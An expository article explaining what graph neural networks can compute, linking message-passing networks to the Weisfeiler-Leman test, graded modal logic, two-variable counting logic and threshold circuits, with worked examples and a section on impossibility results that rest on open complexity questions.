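# What the logical expressiveness of graph neural networks tells us about what they can and cannot compute

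## Graphs, message passing and formulas about nodes

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them. The network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) at every node and updates it over several rounds by combining it with the vectors of the node's neighbours. Franco Scarselli and colleagues proposed models of this kind in 2009. Many kinds of data are already graphs, such as molecules, which consist of atoms and bonds, and social networks, which consist of people and the accounts they follow. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) surveys twelve fields that use GNNs, including recommendation, drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection. *AICON* (2026) presents an operational global weather-forecasting model that passes messages over a graph at every stage of its computation.

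A formula of logic can also pick out nodes in a graph, for example all the red nodes that have a blue neighbour, so logic gives us a way to study what GNNs can compute. Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* that once a class of networks matches a logic, everything already known about the logic carries over to the networks. Understanding such a match requires the exact rule by which a network updates its vectors and the exact grammar of the formulas.

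### Coloured graphs and the update rule

The basic theory works with finite, undirected graphs in which every node has one colour from a fixed list. A colour is whatever label the data supplies, such as the chemical element of an atom. Grohe (2021) notes in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* that the results extend to directed graphs with labels on the edges.

A node classifier is a function that assigns true or false to every node of every graph. For example, it can be used to decide whether to recommend a certain person to a user. Whether a molecule is toxic is a property of the whole graph, so a network that predicts it needs one more step at the end.

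*Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2026) gives two reasons not to feed a graph to an ordinary neural network as one long vector listing all its edges and colours. An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs, but graphs vary in size. It may also give different outputs for two graphs that differ only in the order of their nodes, even though they are really the same graph. A GNN avoids both problems by applying the same small computation at every node and treating the neighbours' vectors as a multiset, a collection in which order does not matter but repetition does. For example, {{blue, blue}} differs from {{blue}}, while {{blue, red}} and {{red, blue}} are the same.

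Each round of updating is a layer. Write h(v) for the vector at node v before the layer and h′(v) for the vector after it. In the simplest common design the rule is

h′(v) = σ( h(v) C + s(v) A + b ), where s(v) is the sum of h(u) over all neighbours u of v.

Here C and A are matrices of weights and b is a vector called the bias; training sets the numbers in all three. C multiplies the node's own vector, and A multiplies the sum of its neighbours' vectors. The activation function σ applies to each entry separately. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit or ReLU, max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with 0. Much of the theory uses the truncated ReLU, min(max(x, 0), 1), which also replaces numbers above 1 with 1.

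Each node's first vector encodes its colour as a 1 in the position for that colour and 0 elsewhere. After the last layer, a classification function turns the node's final vector into true or false. This kind of network is called a local network, or AC-GNN (for aggregate-combine). It has the same number of layers for every graph. Each layer moves information along one edge, so a network with L layers can only use information from within L edges of the node it is classifying.

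### One layer by hand

An example graph has five nodes in a row, a – b – c – d – e, coloured blue, red, blue, green and red. The vector entries stand for red, blue and green, in that order, so b starts with (1, 0, 0) and d with (0, 0, 1).

Suppose the layer turns three numbers into two. The first row of C, for red, is (1, 0), and the second row of A, for blue, is (0, 1). All other rows of both matrices are zero, and so is the bias. The first new number is then 1 if the node is red and 0 otherwise. The second is the number of blue neighbours the node has, which the truncated ReLU caps at 1.

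| Node | Colour | Neighbours | Sum over neighbours | Before σ | After σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | blue | b | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| b | red | a, c | (0, 2, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| c | blue | b, d | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| d | green | c, e | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| e | red | d | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The truncation changes only the 2 at node b, which becomes a 1. The second number then shows only whether a node has any blue neighbours, not how many.

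A second layer can combine the two answers by adding the two numbers, with a bias of −1, and ignoring the neighbours. Node b gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Nodes d and e get 0, and a and c get −1, which the activation raises to 0. If the classification function returns true exactly when the final number is 1, the network picks out b, the only red node on the path with a blue neighbour.

### Other ways to aggregate, and the readout

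The standard ways to turn a multiset of vectors into a single vector are the sum, the maximum and the mean, each taken entry by entry. At node b, with its two blue neighbours, the sum is (0, 2, 0), while the maximum and the mean are both (0, 1, 0), so neither distinguishes two blue neighbours from one. At c, whose neighbours are red and green, the maximum is (1, 0, 1) and the mean is (½, 0, ½). The mean preserves the proportion of neighbours of each colour but not their number, and the maximum preserves neither.

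Networks in real use are often more elaborate than this. *AICON* has sixteen layers in its central part alone, and they use attention, a learned weighting of the neighbours, instead of the simple rule's plain sum. The theory allows for such designs to some extent, because Barceló and colleagues define a local network with arbitrary functions for aggregating the neighbours' vectors and for combining the result with the node's own. Their proofs that no network exists cover every choice of these functions, while their proofs that one does exist mostly build it with the simple rule above.

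A readout network, or ACR-GNN (aggregate-combine-readout), adds one term to the rule:

h′(v) = σ( h(v) C + s(v) A + g R + b ), where g is the sum of h(u) over all nodes u of the graph.

R is another matrix of weights. The vector g is the same for every node, and on the five-node path it starts as (2, 2, 1) because the path has two red nodes, two blue and one green. With g, a network can pick out the red nodes of any graph that contains a green node, however far away. The first layer gets "red" through C and "some node is green" through R, and the second adds the two and subtracts 1 as before. On the path, this gives true at b and e. Grohe mentions an essentially equivalent device, an extra "virtual" node with an edge to every other node.

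The word "readout" has two meanings. In much of the literature it means a single summary, computed after the last layer, that turns a GNN into a classifier of whole graphs. In a readout network, every layer computes a summary and feeds it back into the vectors of the individual nodes.

### Formulas with one free variable

First-order logic (FO) makes statements about a graph out of a few basic ones: Red(x) for "x is red", and likewise for the other colours, E(x, y) for "there is an edge between x and y", and x = y. It joins them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or), and it has the quantifiers ∃y, "there is a node y such that", and ∀y, "for all nodes y". The property that the two-layer network computed looks like this:

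Red(x) ∧ ∃y ( E(x, y) ∧ Blue(y) )

A quantifier binds y but not x, so x is free, and the formula has a truth value only once we choose a node for x. An FO formula with exactly one free variable is therefore a node classifier. This one is true at b and false at the other four nodes of the path.

To say "at least two blue neighbours" in FO, one has to name two nodes and add that they differ. The counting quantifier ∃≥k, "there are at least k nodes such that", is shorter:

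∃≥2 y ( E(x, y) ∧ Blue(y) )

Counting quantifiers don't increase what FO can define, because "at least k nodes" can also be expressed with k variables and inequalities stating that they are distinct. They do reduce the number of variables needed. In Grohe's example, the statement that every node has at least d neighbours needs two variables with counting quantifiers and at least d + 1 without them.

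Two restricted logics matter for GNNs. The smaller is graded modal logic (GML), in which a quantifier may only range over the neighbours of the current node. It has four rules:

- Col(x) is a formula for every colour Col.
- If φ(x) is a formula, so is ¬φ(x).
- If φ(x) and ψ(x) are formulas, so is φ(x) ∧ ψ(x).
- If φ is a formula and k is a positive whole number, then ∃≥k y ( E(x, y) ∧ φ(y) ) is a formula. It is true at a node if at least k of its neighbours satisfy φ.

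The logic can express "all" using negation. For example, "all neighbours of x are blue" means that it is not the case that at least one neighbour of x is not blue. The same logic has long been used in knowledge representation under the name ALCQ, and Barceló and colleagues note that the web ontology language OWL 2 relies on it.

Formulas can sit inside one another. "x has a neighbour that has at least two blue neighbours" is

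∃≥1 y ( E(x, y) ∧ ∃≥2 x ( E(y, x) ∧ Blue(x) ) )

We evaluate the formula from the inside out. On the path, the inner part, "at least two blue neighbours", is true only at b. The whole formula is therefore true at b's neighbours, a and c, and false at b, d and e. Each step needs only the previous step's answers at neighbouring nodes, which is the kind of information a layer of a local network can access.

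The inner quantifier uses the name x a second time, for a new node. That is legal, and it is why two variable names are enough for any GML formula, however deep the nesting. The wider logic C2 (FOC₂ in the notation of Barceló and colleagues) consists of all formulas that use only two variable names, counting quantifiers included, and it drops the demand that quantifiers stay among the neighbours. One of their examples is

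Red(x) ∧ ∃y ( ¬E(x, y) ∧ ∃≥2 x ( E(y, x) ∧ Blue(x) ) )

The formula is true of a red node x if some node that is not a neighbour of x has at least two blue neighbours. On the path it holds at e, because b has two blue neighbours and there is no edge between b and e. It also holds at b, because y can be b itself and b is not its own neighbour. GML cannot express the condition ¬E(x, y) or "there is a green node somewhere". FO can express "x lies on a triangle" with three variables, but no formula of C2 defines it.

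### What it means to capture a formula

A network captures a formula if the two agree on every node of every graph, with the same weights for graphs of all sizes. Grohe's definition allows the network's output to be approximate. It must be at least 1 − ε where the formula is true and at most ε where it is false, for some fixed ε below ½.

To capture a formula, a network must agree with it on every graph, which is a strict requirement. Suppose we replace the two-layer network with a single layer that computes σ(r + n − 1), where r is 1 for a red node and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of blue neighbours. On the path, this gives 1 at b and 0 everywhere else, which matches the formula "x is red and has a blue neighbour". But if we add an edge between a and d, the green node d has two blue neighbours, and the layer wrongly gives it 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. The single layer therefore doesn't capture the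 formula, even though it agrees with it on the original path. The two-layer network cuts the count down to 1 before adding, so it gives the right answer on every graph and captures the formula.

Earlier theoretical work mostly compared GNNs with the Weisfeiler-Leman test, an old procedure for checking whether two graphs have the same structure, to determine which nodes a network can tell apart. Barceló and colleagues studied the related question of which formulas some network of a given class can capture. They proved that the FO formulas captured by local networks are exactly those with an equivalent in GML, and that readout networks capture all of C2. Exactly which FO formulas readout networks capture is still unknown, and Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, call this "a difficult open question".

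Theorems of this sort are about what weights are possible, whereas a working network gets its weights from training. Some conclusions still apply to trained networks. If no network in a class captures a formula, then no amount of data will train one that does. But a network fails to capture a formula if it gets even one node wrong in one enormous graph, and such a network may still work well enough for its users. Conversely, suitable weights may exist, but training may still produce something like the shortcut, which fits every training example and goes wrong when an edge appears in a new place.

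## Telling nodes apart and computing a property

Knowing which nodes a network can tell apart does not settle which properties it can compute, or vice versa. The two questions are easy to confuse because both involve the Weisfeiler-Leman test and the logic C2.

### The Weisfeiler-Leman test

The Weisfeiler-Leman test (WL) takes its name from a 1968 paper by Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman, but the simple version that matters here is older. The earliest source that Grohe knows of is a 1965 paper by H. L. Morgan on describing chemical structures to a machine. The test recolours the nodes in rounds:

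1. Every node starts with its given colour. If the graph has no colours, all nodes start with the same one.
2. In each round, a node's new colour is a pair, consisting of its old colour and the multiset of its neighbours' old colours. Two nodes get the same new colour exactly when they had the same old colour and have equally many neighbours of every old colour.
3. The test stops when a round splits no group of same-coloured nodes any further. On a graph with n nodes this takes fewer than n rounds.

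To compare two graphs, we run the test on both and count the nodes of each colour. If the counts differ, the graphs are different, but matching counts don't prove that the graphs are the same.

On a path of five uncoloured nodes, the first round separates the two end nodes, which have one neighbour, from the other three, which have two. The second round separates the middle node from the two beside it, because neither of its neighbours is an end node. The third round changes nothing. Two different nodes end up with the same colour exactly when reversing the path swaps them.

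The test cannot distinguish a ring of six uncoloured nodes from two separate triangles of uncoloured nodes. The graphs are different, since the ring is in one piece and has no triangles. But every node starts with the same colour, A, and has exactly two neighbours, so the first round gives every node the same new colour, (A, {{A, A}}). No group splits, so the test stops with six nodes of one colour in each graph. The same thing happens with any two uncoloured graphs of equal size in which every node has the same number of neighbours.

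### Networks draw the same distinctions as WL

One layer of a local network is much like one round of WL, since both combine a node's own data with the multiset of its neighbours' data. Two groups turned this resemblance into a theorem in 2019, independently of each other: Christopher Morris and colleagues in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, and Keyulu Xu and colleagues in *How Powerful Are Graph Neural Networks?*

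They first proved that networks can do no better than WL at telling nodes apart. If two nodes have the same colour after L rounds, every local network with L layers gives them the same vector. The proof goes layer by layer. Before the first layer, nodes of the same colour have the same vector. Suppose this still holds after t layers, and take two nodes that have the same colour after t + 1 rounds. They had the same colour after t rounds, and their neighbours can be paired so that the nodes in each pair also had the same colour. The next layer therefore gets the same inputs at both nodes and produces the same outputs. This argument holds for any weights and any choice of aggregation.

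Every local network therefore assigns the same vector to all twelve nodes of the ring and the two triangles, so it cannot determine whether a node lies on a triangle. Adding up the vectors at the end does not distinguish the two graphs either, because each sum consists of six copies of the same vector. A readout in every layer fails for the same reason.

The second half of the theorem is that some network does as well as WL. Such a network needs layers that turn different multisets into different vectors. Grohe presents a construction by Xu and colleagues that works like decimal notation. Suppose no node has more than nine neighbours, and encode red as 0.1, blue as 0.01 and green as 0.001. A node with three red neighbours and two blue ones gets the sum 0.32, whose digits are the counts. Only finitely many sums can occur, so the layer can give each one a new code of the same kind for the next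 round. To keep a node's own colour separate, the construction counts every neighbour twice, so only the node's own code occurs an odd number of times. Because the recoding is a function on finitely many points, an ordinary neural network can approximate it closely enough.

The code fails when a node has too many neighbours. Ten blue neighbours add up to 0.10, the same as one red neighbour. A larger base fixes this. For graphs with up to n nodes, the proof uses base 2n, so it builds a different network for each n. The networks can also be very large. The construction by Xu and colleagues may need exponentially many units in n, while the one by Morris and colleagues needs only polynomially many.

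If no node has more than D neighbours, for some fixed D, then one base is enough for graphs of every size, and only finitely many colours can occur in the first L rounds. A single network with L layers then matches L rounds of WL on all such graphs. Molecules meet this condition because an atom forms only a few bonds, but social networks do not.

### WL draws the same distinctions as C2

In 1992, Jin-Yi Cai, Martin Fürer and Neil Immerman proved that the WL test gives two nodes of a graph the same colour after every round exactly when the nodes satisfy the same formulas of the logic C2.

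One direction holds because C2 can describe every WL colour. On the uncoloured path of five nodes, for example, the middle node is the only one with two neighbours that each have two neighbours:

∃≥2 y ( E(x, y) ∧ ∃≥2 x E(y, x) )

The other direction holds because a quantifier in C2 can only count the neighbours or non-neighbours of the current node that fit some description. The WL colours determine those counts, and each further level of quantifiers requires one more round.

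The theorem gives a quick proof that C2 cannot define "x lies on a triangle". Placed side by side, the ring and the two triangles form a single graph with twelve nodes. WL gives all twelve the same colour, so any C2 formula is true at all of them or at none, but only six lie on a triangle.

Cai, Fürer and Immerman also studied stronger versions of the test, which colour groups of k nodes instead of single nodes and correspond to counting logic with k + 1 variables. No k is enough for all graphs, because for every k from 3 upwards they found two different graphs that the test cannot separate. These graphs have three neighbours at each node and a number of nodes only proportional to k. But k = 3 is enough for all graphs that can be drawn on a page without crossing edges. Morris and colleagues designed "higher-order" GNNs to match these stronger tests. These GNNs keep a vector for every group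 of k nodes, which soon takes a lot of memory and computation.

The match with C2 can fail when the two nodes come from different graphs. A C2 formula can count non-neighbours, but WL as described above uses only neighbours. Within one graph this makes no difference, because the non-neighbours of a given colour are the rest of the nodes of that colour. But a node on a ring of three and a node on a ring of six have the same colour in every round, even though the C2 formula "there are at least four nodes" is false in the first graph and true in the second. Grohe shows that when the nodes may come from different graphs, this version of WL matches GML, the logic that quantifies only over neighbours.

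### Why the theorems do not add up to a third one

GNNs draw the same distinctions as WL, and WL draws the same distinctions as C2. It is tempting to conclude that GNNs can compute every property that C2 can define. Barceló and colleagues warn against this inference and give a simple counterexample. Let a node count as true if its graph contains an isolated node, meaning a node with no neighbours at all. C2 can define this:

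∃y ¬∃x E(y, x)

The formula doesn't depend on the node we are classifying, so in any given graph it is true at every node or false at every node. A local network computes the same vectors on a triangle whether or not the graph also contains an isolated node, because no message arrives from that node. The formula's truth value differs between these two graphs, so the network must be wrong in one of them.

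This doesn't contradict either theorem. The property never treats two nodes of the same graph differently, so it asks for no distinction that WL misses. In fact, for each graph taken alone there is a network that gets every node right. It is either the network that always answers true or the one that always answers false. What we lack is one network that gives the right answer for both graphs. The inference confuses these two statements:

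- For every graph, there is a network that is right on all of its nodes.
- There is a network that, for every graph, is right on all of its nodes.

The two theorems imply the first statement for every C2 property. In a given graph, nodes with the same WL colour satisfy the same C2 formulas. Some network attains those colours, and its classification function can assign the correct answer to each one. But capturing a formula requires the second statement, in which one network must work for every graph. Luo and Virtema (2026), in *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks*, call this uniform expressivity and credit Barceló and colleagues with first characterising it for GNNs.

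Between the two statements there is a third possibility, a separate network for each number of nodes. Here is how four properties fare with local networks:

| Property of node x | One network per graph | One network per graph size | One network for all graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is red and has a blue neighbour | yes | yes | yes |
| a path leads from x to a red node | yes | yes | no |
| the graph has an isolated node | yes | no | no |
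| x lies on a triangle | no | no | no |

A network can compute the second property by starting with the red nodes marked and having each layer also mark the neighbours of marked nodes. On a graph with n nodes, n − 1 layers are always enough. But a network with a fixed number of layers L fails when the nearest red node is L + 1 edges away.

Knowing the size of the graph does not help a local network compute the third property. A triangle plus a separate edge and a triangle plus two isolated nodes both have five nodes, but a local network gives the triangle the same vectors in both graphs. A readout network can compute this property on all graphs by checking each node for neighbours and then adding up the results. Computing the fourth property fails even on one fixed graph, the one with a ring and two triangles.

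The common statement that GNNs are "as powerful as WL" is correct for the first column, but it does not establish whether a single network computes a given property on graphs larger than those in its training data.

### A different network for every graph size

The middle column matters because in practice we often know a limit on the size of the graphs. But if the networks can grow without restriction, they can store the answer for every case. *The Descriptive Complexity of Graph Neural Networks* (Grohe, 2023) works out what they can still compute when their size is restricted.

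He considers a family of GNNs, one for each number of nodes n, with two restrictions. First, both the number of message-passing layers and the depth of the ordinary neural networks inside each layer must stay below a fixed bound for all n. Second, the weight must grow at most polynomially with n. The weight of a GNN is the number of its units plus the sum of the absolute values of its parameters. The restriction on depth already rules out the second property in the table, which needs more layers for longer paths.

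The matching logic is GFO+C, the guarded fragment of first-order logic with counting. Like GML, it quantifies only over the neighbours of the current node. But in GML's "at least k neighbours", k is a constant, whereas GFO+C has variables for numbers. Its formulas can count the neighbours that satisfy a condition, then add, multiply and compare these counts. For example, they can express "x has twice as many red neighbours as blue ones" or "the number of x's neighbours is prime".

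A family of networks, one for each graph size n, can decide whether a node's number of neighbours is prime. The network for size n has a small group of units for each prime p below n, which outputs 1 if the node has exactly p neighbours and 0 otherwise. Adding these outputs gives the answer, and the total weight grows only polynomially in n. No single network that uses sums and ReLU can do this for all n. If a graph consists of a centre node joined to k neighbours, with no other edges, the network's output at the centre is a polynomial in k once k is large enough. A polynomial eventually keeps rising, keeps falling or stays constant, so the output cannot keep switching between "prime" and "not prime" as k grows.

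Grohe proved that these restricted families compute exactly the properties that GFO+C can define with "built-in relations", which are tables of facts about numbers that a formula can use. The tables can be arbitrary, and they play the same role in the logic as the free choice of new weights for each n in the networks.

For a single GNN with rational weights and piecewise linear activations, such as ReLU, he proved that GFO+C suffices without any built-in relations. Together with Barceló and colleagues' result on GML, this puts single networks strictly between the two logics. They can express everything in GML and also some arithmetic, such as "twice as many red neighbours as blue ones", but not everything in GFO+C, as the primes show.

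The theorem about families allows arbitrary real weights and smooth activation functions such as the logistic function. Real numbers can have infinitely many digits, but they give networks no advantage over a logic that handles only whole numbers, because a small change to the weights changes the output only slightly. A network with rational weights and piecewise linear activations can therefore approximate the original network closely enough, and the logic can simulate its arithmetic.

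### Threshold circuits

This result also relates GNNs to TC0, a class from ordinary complexity theory. TC0 is defined by threshold circuits, which compute with bits and have AND, OR and NOT gates as well as gates that output 1 if at least t of their inputs are 1. A problem is in TC0 if such circuits can solve it, using one circuit per input length, with polynomial size and fixed depth. Fixed depth means that the number of steps does not grow with the input if all gates at the same level work in parallel. Problems in TC0 include multiplying or dividing long numbers and adding up a long list of them.

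Every property that one of Grohe's families computes is in TC0, but some properties in TC0 can't be computed by any such family. One example is whether a node x lies on a triangle. A circuit can check this by testing each pair of other nodes with an AND gate and combining the results with an OR gate. This works because the circuit's input lists the nodes in some order, so each node can be identified by its position, whereas a GNN can tell nodes apart only by their colours.

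Random initialisation removes this handicap by adding random numbers to each node's first vector. With high probability, no two nodes get the same numbers. To see the effect, suppose one node in the ring and one in the triangles are coloured red. The red node's two neighbours are also neighbours of each other in the triangles but not in the ring, so WL now separates the two graphs in its second round.

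Grohe proved that the restricted families compute exactly TC0 when they have both random initialisation and a readout. The network must give the right answer with probability at least ¾. The proof that they can compute everything in TC0 uses the random numbers to order the nodes, since first-order logic with counting and built-in relations was already known to match TC0 on ordered graphs. The proof that they can compute nothing more removes the randomness. Running many copies of the network and taking a majority vote makes errors so rare that some fixed choice of the random numbers is right for all graphs of size n at once. The circuit for size n can have those numbers built in.

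Ralph Abboud and colleagues (2021) had shown that GNNs with random initialisation can approximate every function on graphs of a given size n, but their networks may be exponentially large, and the depth grows with n. Grohe's theorem was the first to establish a limit for randomly initialised networks of a more realistic size.

### Impossibility claims that depend on an open problem

The limits that WL places on GNNs are unconditional. Limits that come from TC0 are often weaker, because it is hard to prove that a problem lies outside TC0.

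The standard comparison is with NC1, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains TC0, and most complexity theorists believe that it is larger, but nobody has proved it. Deciding whether a graph is connected is at least as hard as every problem in NC1, so if this problem were in TC0, the two classes would be equal. If they differ, no restricted family with random initialisation and readout can solve it. We need some such assumption to draw this conclusion, but not for GNNs without random initialisation, because they cannot tell the ring from the two triangles, and only the ring is connected.

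Some papers overlook this difference. *Fundamental Limits of Crystalline Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that GNNs that predict crystal structures from the positions of atoms, with a constant number of layers and polynomial precision, lie in uniform TC0, where one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. The paper says such results show which problems the models "provably cannot" solve, but that holds only for problems proven to lie outside uniform TC0. Those problems, such as deciding the truth of logical formulas with many alternating quantifiers, have little to do with crystals. For a problem like connectivity, the result shows only that the models cannot solve it unless TC0 equals NC1.

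Whether TC0 equals NC1 appears to be still open in early December 2026, with no report of a proof either way. AI systems settled several old questions in complexity theory that autumn, so its status could have changed. In October OpenAI released proofs of the unique games conjecture and that randomness adds no power to computation with logarithmic memory. Neither result concerns threshold circuits, and according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), none of that month's first batch of results brought a resolution of P versus NP any closer.

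In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. This is a lower bound on circuits that add and multiply numbers, and does not carry over to circuits that compute with bits. The same is true of OpenAI's proof, a day later, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. However, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) uses that paper's methods to show that Boolean circuits checking a list for repeated entries must grow faster than the list. This problem is in TC0, since a circuit can compare all pairs of entries at once, so the bound cannot separate TC0 from anything larger.

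The situation could change quickly. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that a month before a proof appeared that 9/4 is optimal for matrix multiplication, the possibility of such a proof had not occurred to the post's author. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, now expects a proof of P ≠ NP soon, though that would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1.

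Even a widely used assumption can turn out to be false. For over twenty years, researchers derived hardness results from the exponential-time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a basic problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts that OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026 by giving a faster algorithm. The results that relied on the hypothesis lost their support, and the conditional limits on GNNs would lose theirs if someone proved that TC0 equals NC1.

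## The logic that matches local networks

When a single local network has to work on graphs of every size, there is an exact limit on the FO formulas it can capture, and this limit doesn't depend on any open problem. Barceló and colleagues proved the following theorem:

> Some local network captures an FO formula if and only if the formula is equivalent to a formula of GML.

Two formulas are equivalent if they are true at the same nodes of every graph, so it makes no difference how we write the property down. For example, the formula

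∃y ∃z ( E(x, y) ∧ E(x, z) ∧ ¬(y = z) ∧ Blue(y) ∧ Blue(z) )

has three variables and an equality sign, which GML does not allow. But it is equivalent to "x has at least two blue neighbours", which is in GML, so some local network captures it.

The proof of the "if" half of the theorem is constructive and shows how to turn any GML formula into weights. The "only if" half is harder to prove because the proof has to rule out every possible network. The proof relies on a result from finite model theory, the study of what formulas can define in finite structures.

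### Turning a formula into weights

Take the formula "x is red and has at least two blue neighbours":

Red(x) ∧ ∃≥2 y ( E(x, y) ∧ Blue(y) )

Modal logicians leave out the variables and write ◇≥2 for "at least two neighbours satisfy". *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses this notation in its example, p₁ ∧ ◇≥2 p₂, which has the same form.

Barceló and colleagues give every node a vector with one entry for each subformula. By the last layer, an entry should be 1 if its subformula is true at the node and 0 if it is false. This formula has four subformulas, counting the formula itself:

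| Entry | Subformula | New value in each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x is red | the node's own entry 1 |
| 2 | x is blue | the node's own entry 2 |
| 3 | x has at least two blue neighbours | σ(sum of the neighbours' entries 2, minus 1) |
| 4 | x is red and has at least two blue neighbours | σ(own entry 1 + own entry 3 − 1) |

Here σ is the truncated ReLU. The table is the simple update rule with C₁₁ = C₂₂ = C₁₄ = C₃₄ = 1, A₂₃ = 1, b₃ = b₄ = −1 and zeros everywhere else. Entries 1 and 2 start with the node's colour, and entries 3 and 4 start at 0.

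This is what happens at a red node with one, two or three blue neighbours:

| Blue neighbours | Start | Entry 3 before σ | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 − 1 = 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 − 1 = 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 − 1 = 2 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |

After layer 1, entry 3 is correct but entry 4 is still 0 in every row, because layer 1 computed it from the old value of entry 3. Layer 2 corrects entry 4, and the classification function then only has to read it off.

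The cap at 1 is essential, as in the earlier two-layer example. Without it, a green node with three blue neighbours would get 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 in entry 4.

The same recipe works for every GML formula, since each of the four rules for building formulas has its own way of computing an entry:

- For a colour, keep the entry as it is.
- For ¬φ, take 1 minus the node's entry for φ.
- For φ ∧ ψ, add the node's entries for φ and ψ and subtract 1.
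- For "at least k neighbours satisfy φ", add up the neighbours' entries for φ and subtract k − 1.

Each result then goes through σ. In the last case, if m neighbours satisfy φ, the number before σ is m − k + 1. Because m and k are whole numbers, this is at least 1 when m ≥ k and at most 0 when m < k. So σ always returns exactly 0 or 1, and no rounding error builds up from layer to layer, however many neighbours a node has. The matrix weights are all 0, 1 or −1, and the threshold k appears only in the bias.

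The proof that the network is correct is by induction on the subformulas, numbered so that each one comes after its parts. Entry 1 is correct from layer 1 onwards. If all earlier entries are correct from their own layers onwards, then entry i is correct from layer i onwards, because its parts were already correct one layer before. A formula with n subformulas therefore needs at most n layers. The layers all have the same weights, and neither the weights nor the number of layers depends on the graph.

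Plain ReLU works too, because the truncated ReLU of x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) proves that a simple network can always make this replacement. But according to *The logic of rational graph neural networks* (2023), there are GML formulas that no GNN with rational activation functions (ratios of polynomials) can capture.

### A formula that no local network captures

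The formula "x is red and some node is green", or Red(x) ∧ ∃y Green(y), is in FO but has no equivalent in GML. Barceló and colleagues prove that no local network can capture it, but a readout network can with two layers.

Suppose a local network with L layers captures the formula. In a chain of L + 2 red nodes, the formula is false at the first node because there is no green node, so the network must output false there. If the last node is recoloured green, the formula becomes true at the first node, and the network must output true. But the last node is L + 1 edges away, and L layers carry information across only L edges, so the first node's final vector does not change and the network still outputs false.

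With one more layer, the network could get this particular chain right, but running more layers on larger graphs does not solve the problem in general. A graph with two nodes, one red and one green, and no edge between them shows why. The formula is true at the red node, but becomes false there if we recolour the green node red. That node has no neighbours, so in every layer it aggregates an empty multiset, and its vectors are the same in both graphs. The two graphs have the same number of nodes and edges, so a rule that sets the number of layers by the size of the graph gives the same number for both.

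Neither argument depends on the weights, the length of the vectors or the way the network aggregates. Both apply whether the network uses a sum, a maximum or a learned attention mechanism, and they allow any function for combining a node's own vector with the result. The "only if" half of the theorem also holds regardless of these choices.

### Unravellings

Local networks also cannot compute whether x lies on a triangle, even though this depends only on x's neighbours and the edges between them. A node on a ring of three lies on a triangle, but a node on a ring of six does not, and both get the same vectors because they have the same *unravelling*.

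The unravelling of a node v to depth L is a tree with one node for every walk of at most L steps starting at v. A walk may go back along an edge it has just used. The root is the walk of length zero, and the children of a walk are the walks that extend it by one step. Each tree node has the colour of the graph node where its walk ends.

For a triangle with nodes x, y and z, the unravelling of x to depth 2 has seven nodes:

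- the root, x
- its children, xy and xz
- the children of xy, which are xyx and xyz
- the children of xz, which are xzx and xzy

Each node in a ring of six also has two neighbours, so the tree again has a root, two children and four grandchildren. If the graphs have no colours, the two trees are identical at every depth, because the tree doesn't show that the walks xyz and xz end at the same node of the triangle.

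A network with L layers computes its answer at a node v only from v's unravelling to depth L. If we run the network on this tree, passing messages only from children to their parents, the root gets the same answer as v. A tree node whose walk ends at u starts with u's colour and, unless it is at the bottom level, has one child for each neighbour of u. After one layer, every tree node above the bottom level therefore has the same vector as the graph node where its walk ends. After two layers, this is true of every tree node at least two levels above the bottom, and after L layers it is true of the root, whose walk ends at v.

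Messages in the tree must pass only from children to parents. Suppose a graph consists of two nodes v and u joined by an edge. The unravelling of v to depth 2 is a line of three nodes, v, vu and vuv. In the graph, u has only one neighbour, but in the line, vu has two, v and vuv, which both stand for v. If we treated the tree as an undirected graph, the formula "x has a neighbour with at least two neighbours" would be false at v in the graph but true at the root of the tree.

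Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026) note in *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes* that a GML formula whose quantifiers are nested L deep also has the same truth value at a node and at the root of the node's unravelling to depth L. The colour that the WL test gives a node after L rounds likewise records the node's unravelling to depth L, so two nodes have the same colour exactly when these trees are the same.

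### From unravellings to a GML formula

If a local network with L layers captures a formula, the formula must have the same truth value at any two nodes with the same unravelling to depth L. Otto (2019) proves in *Graded modal logic and counting bisimulation* that, over finite structures, GML can express every FO formula whose truth at a node depends only on the node's unravellings. Every FO formula that a local network captures is therefore equivalent to a GML formula.

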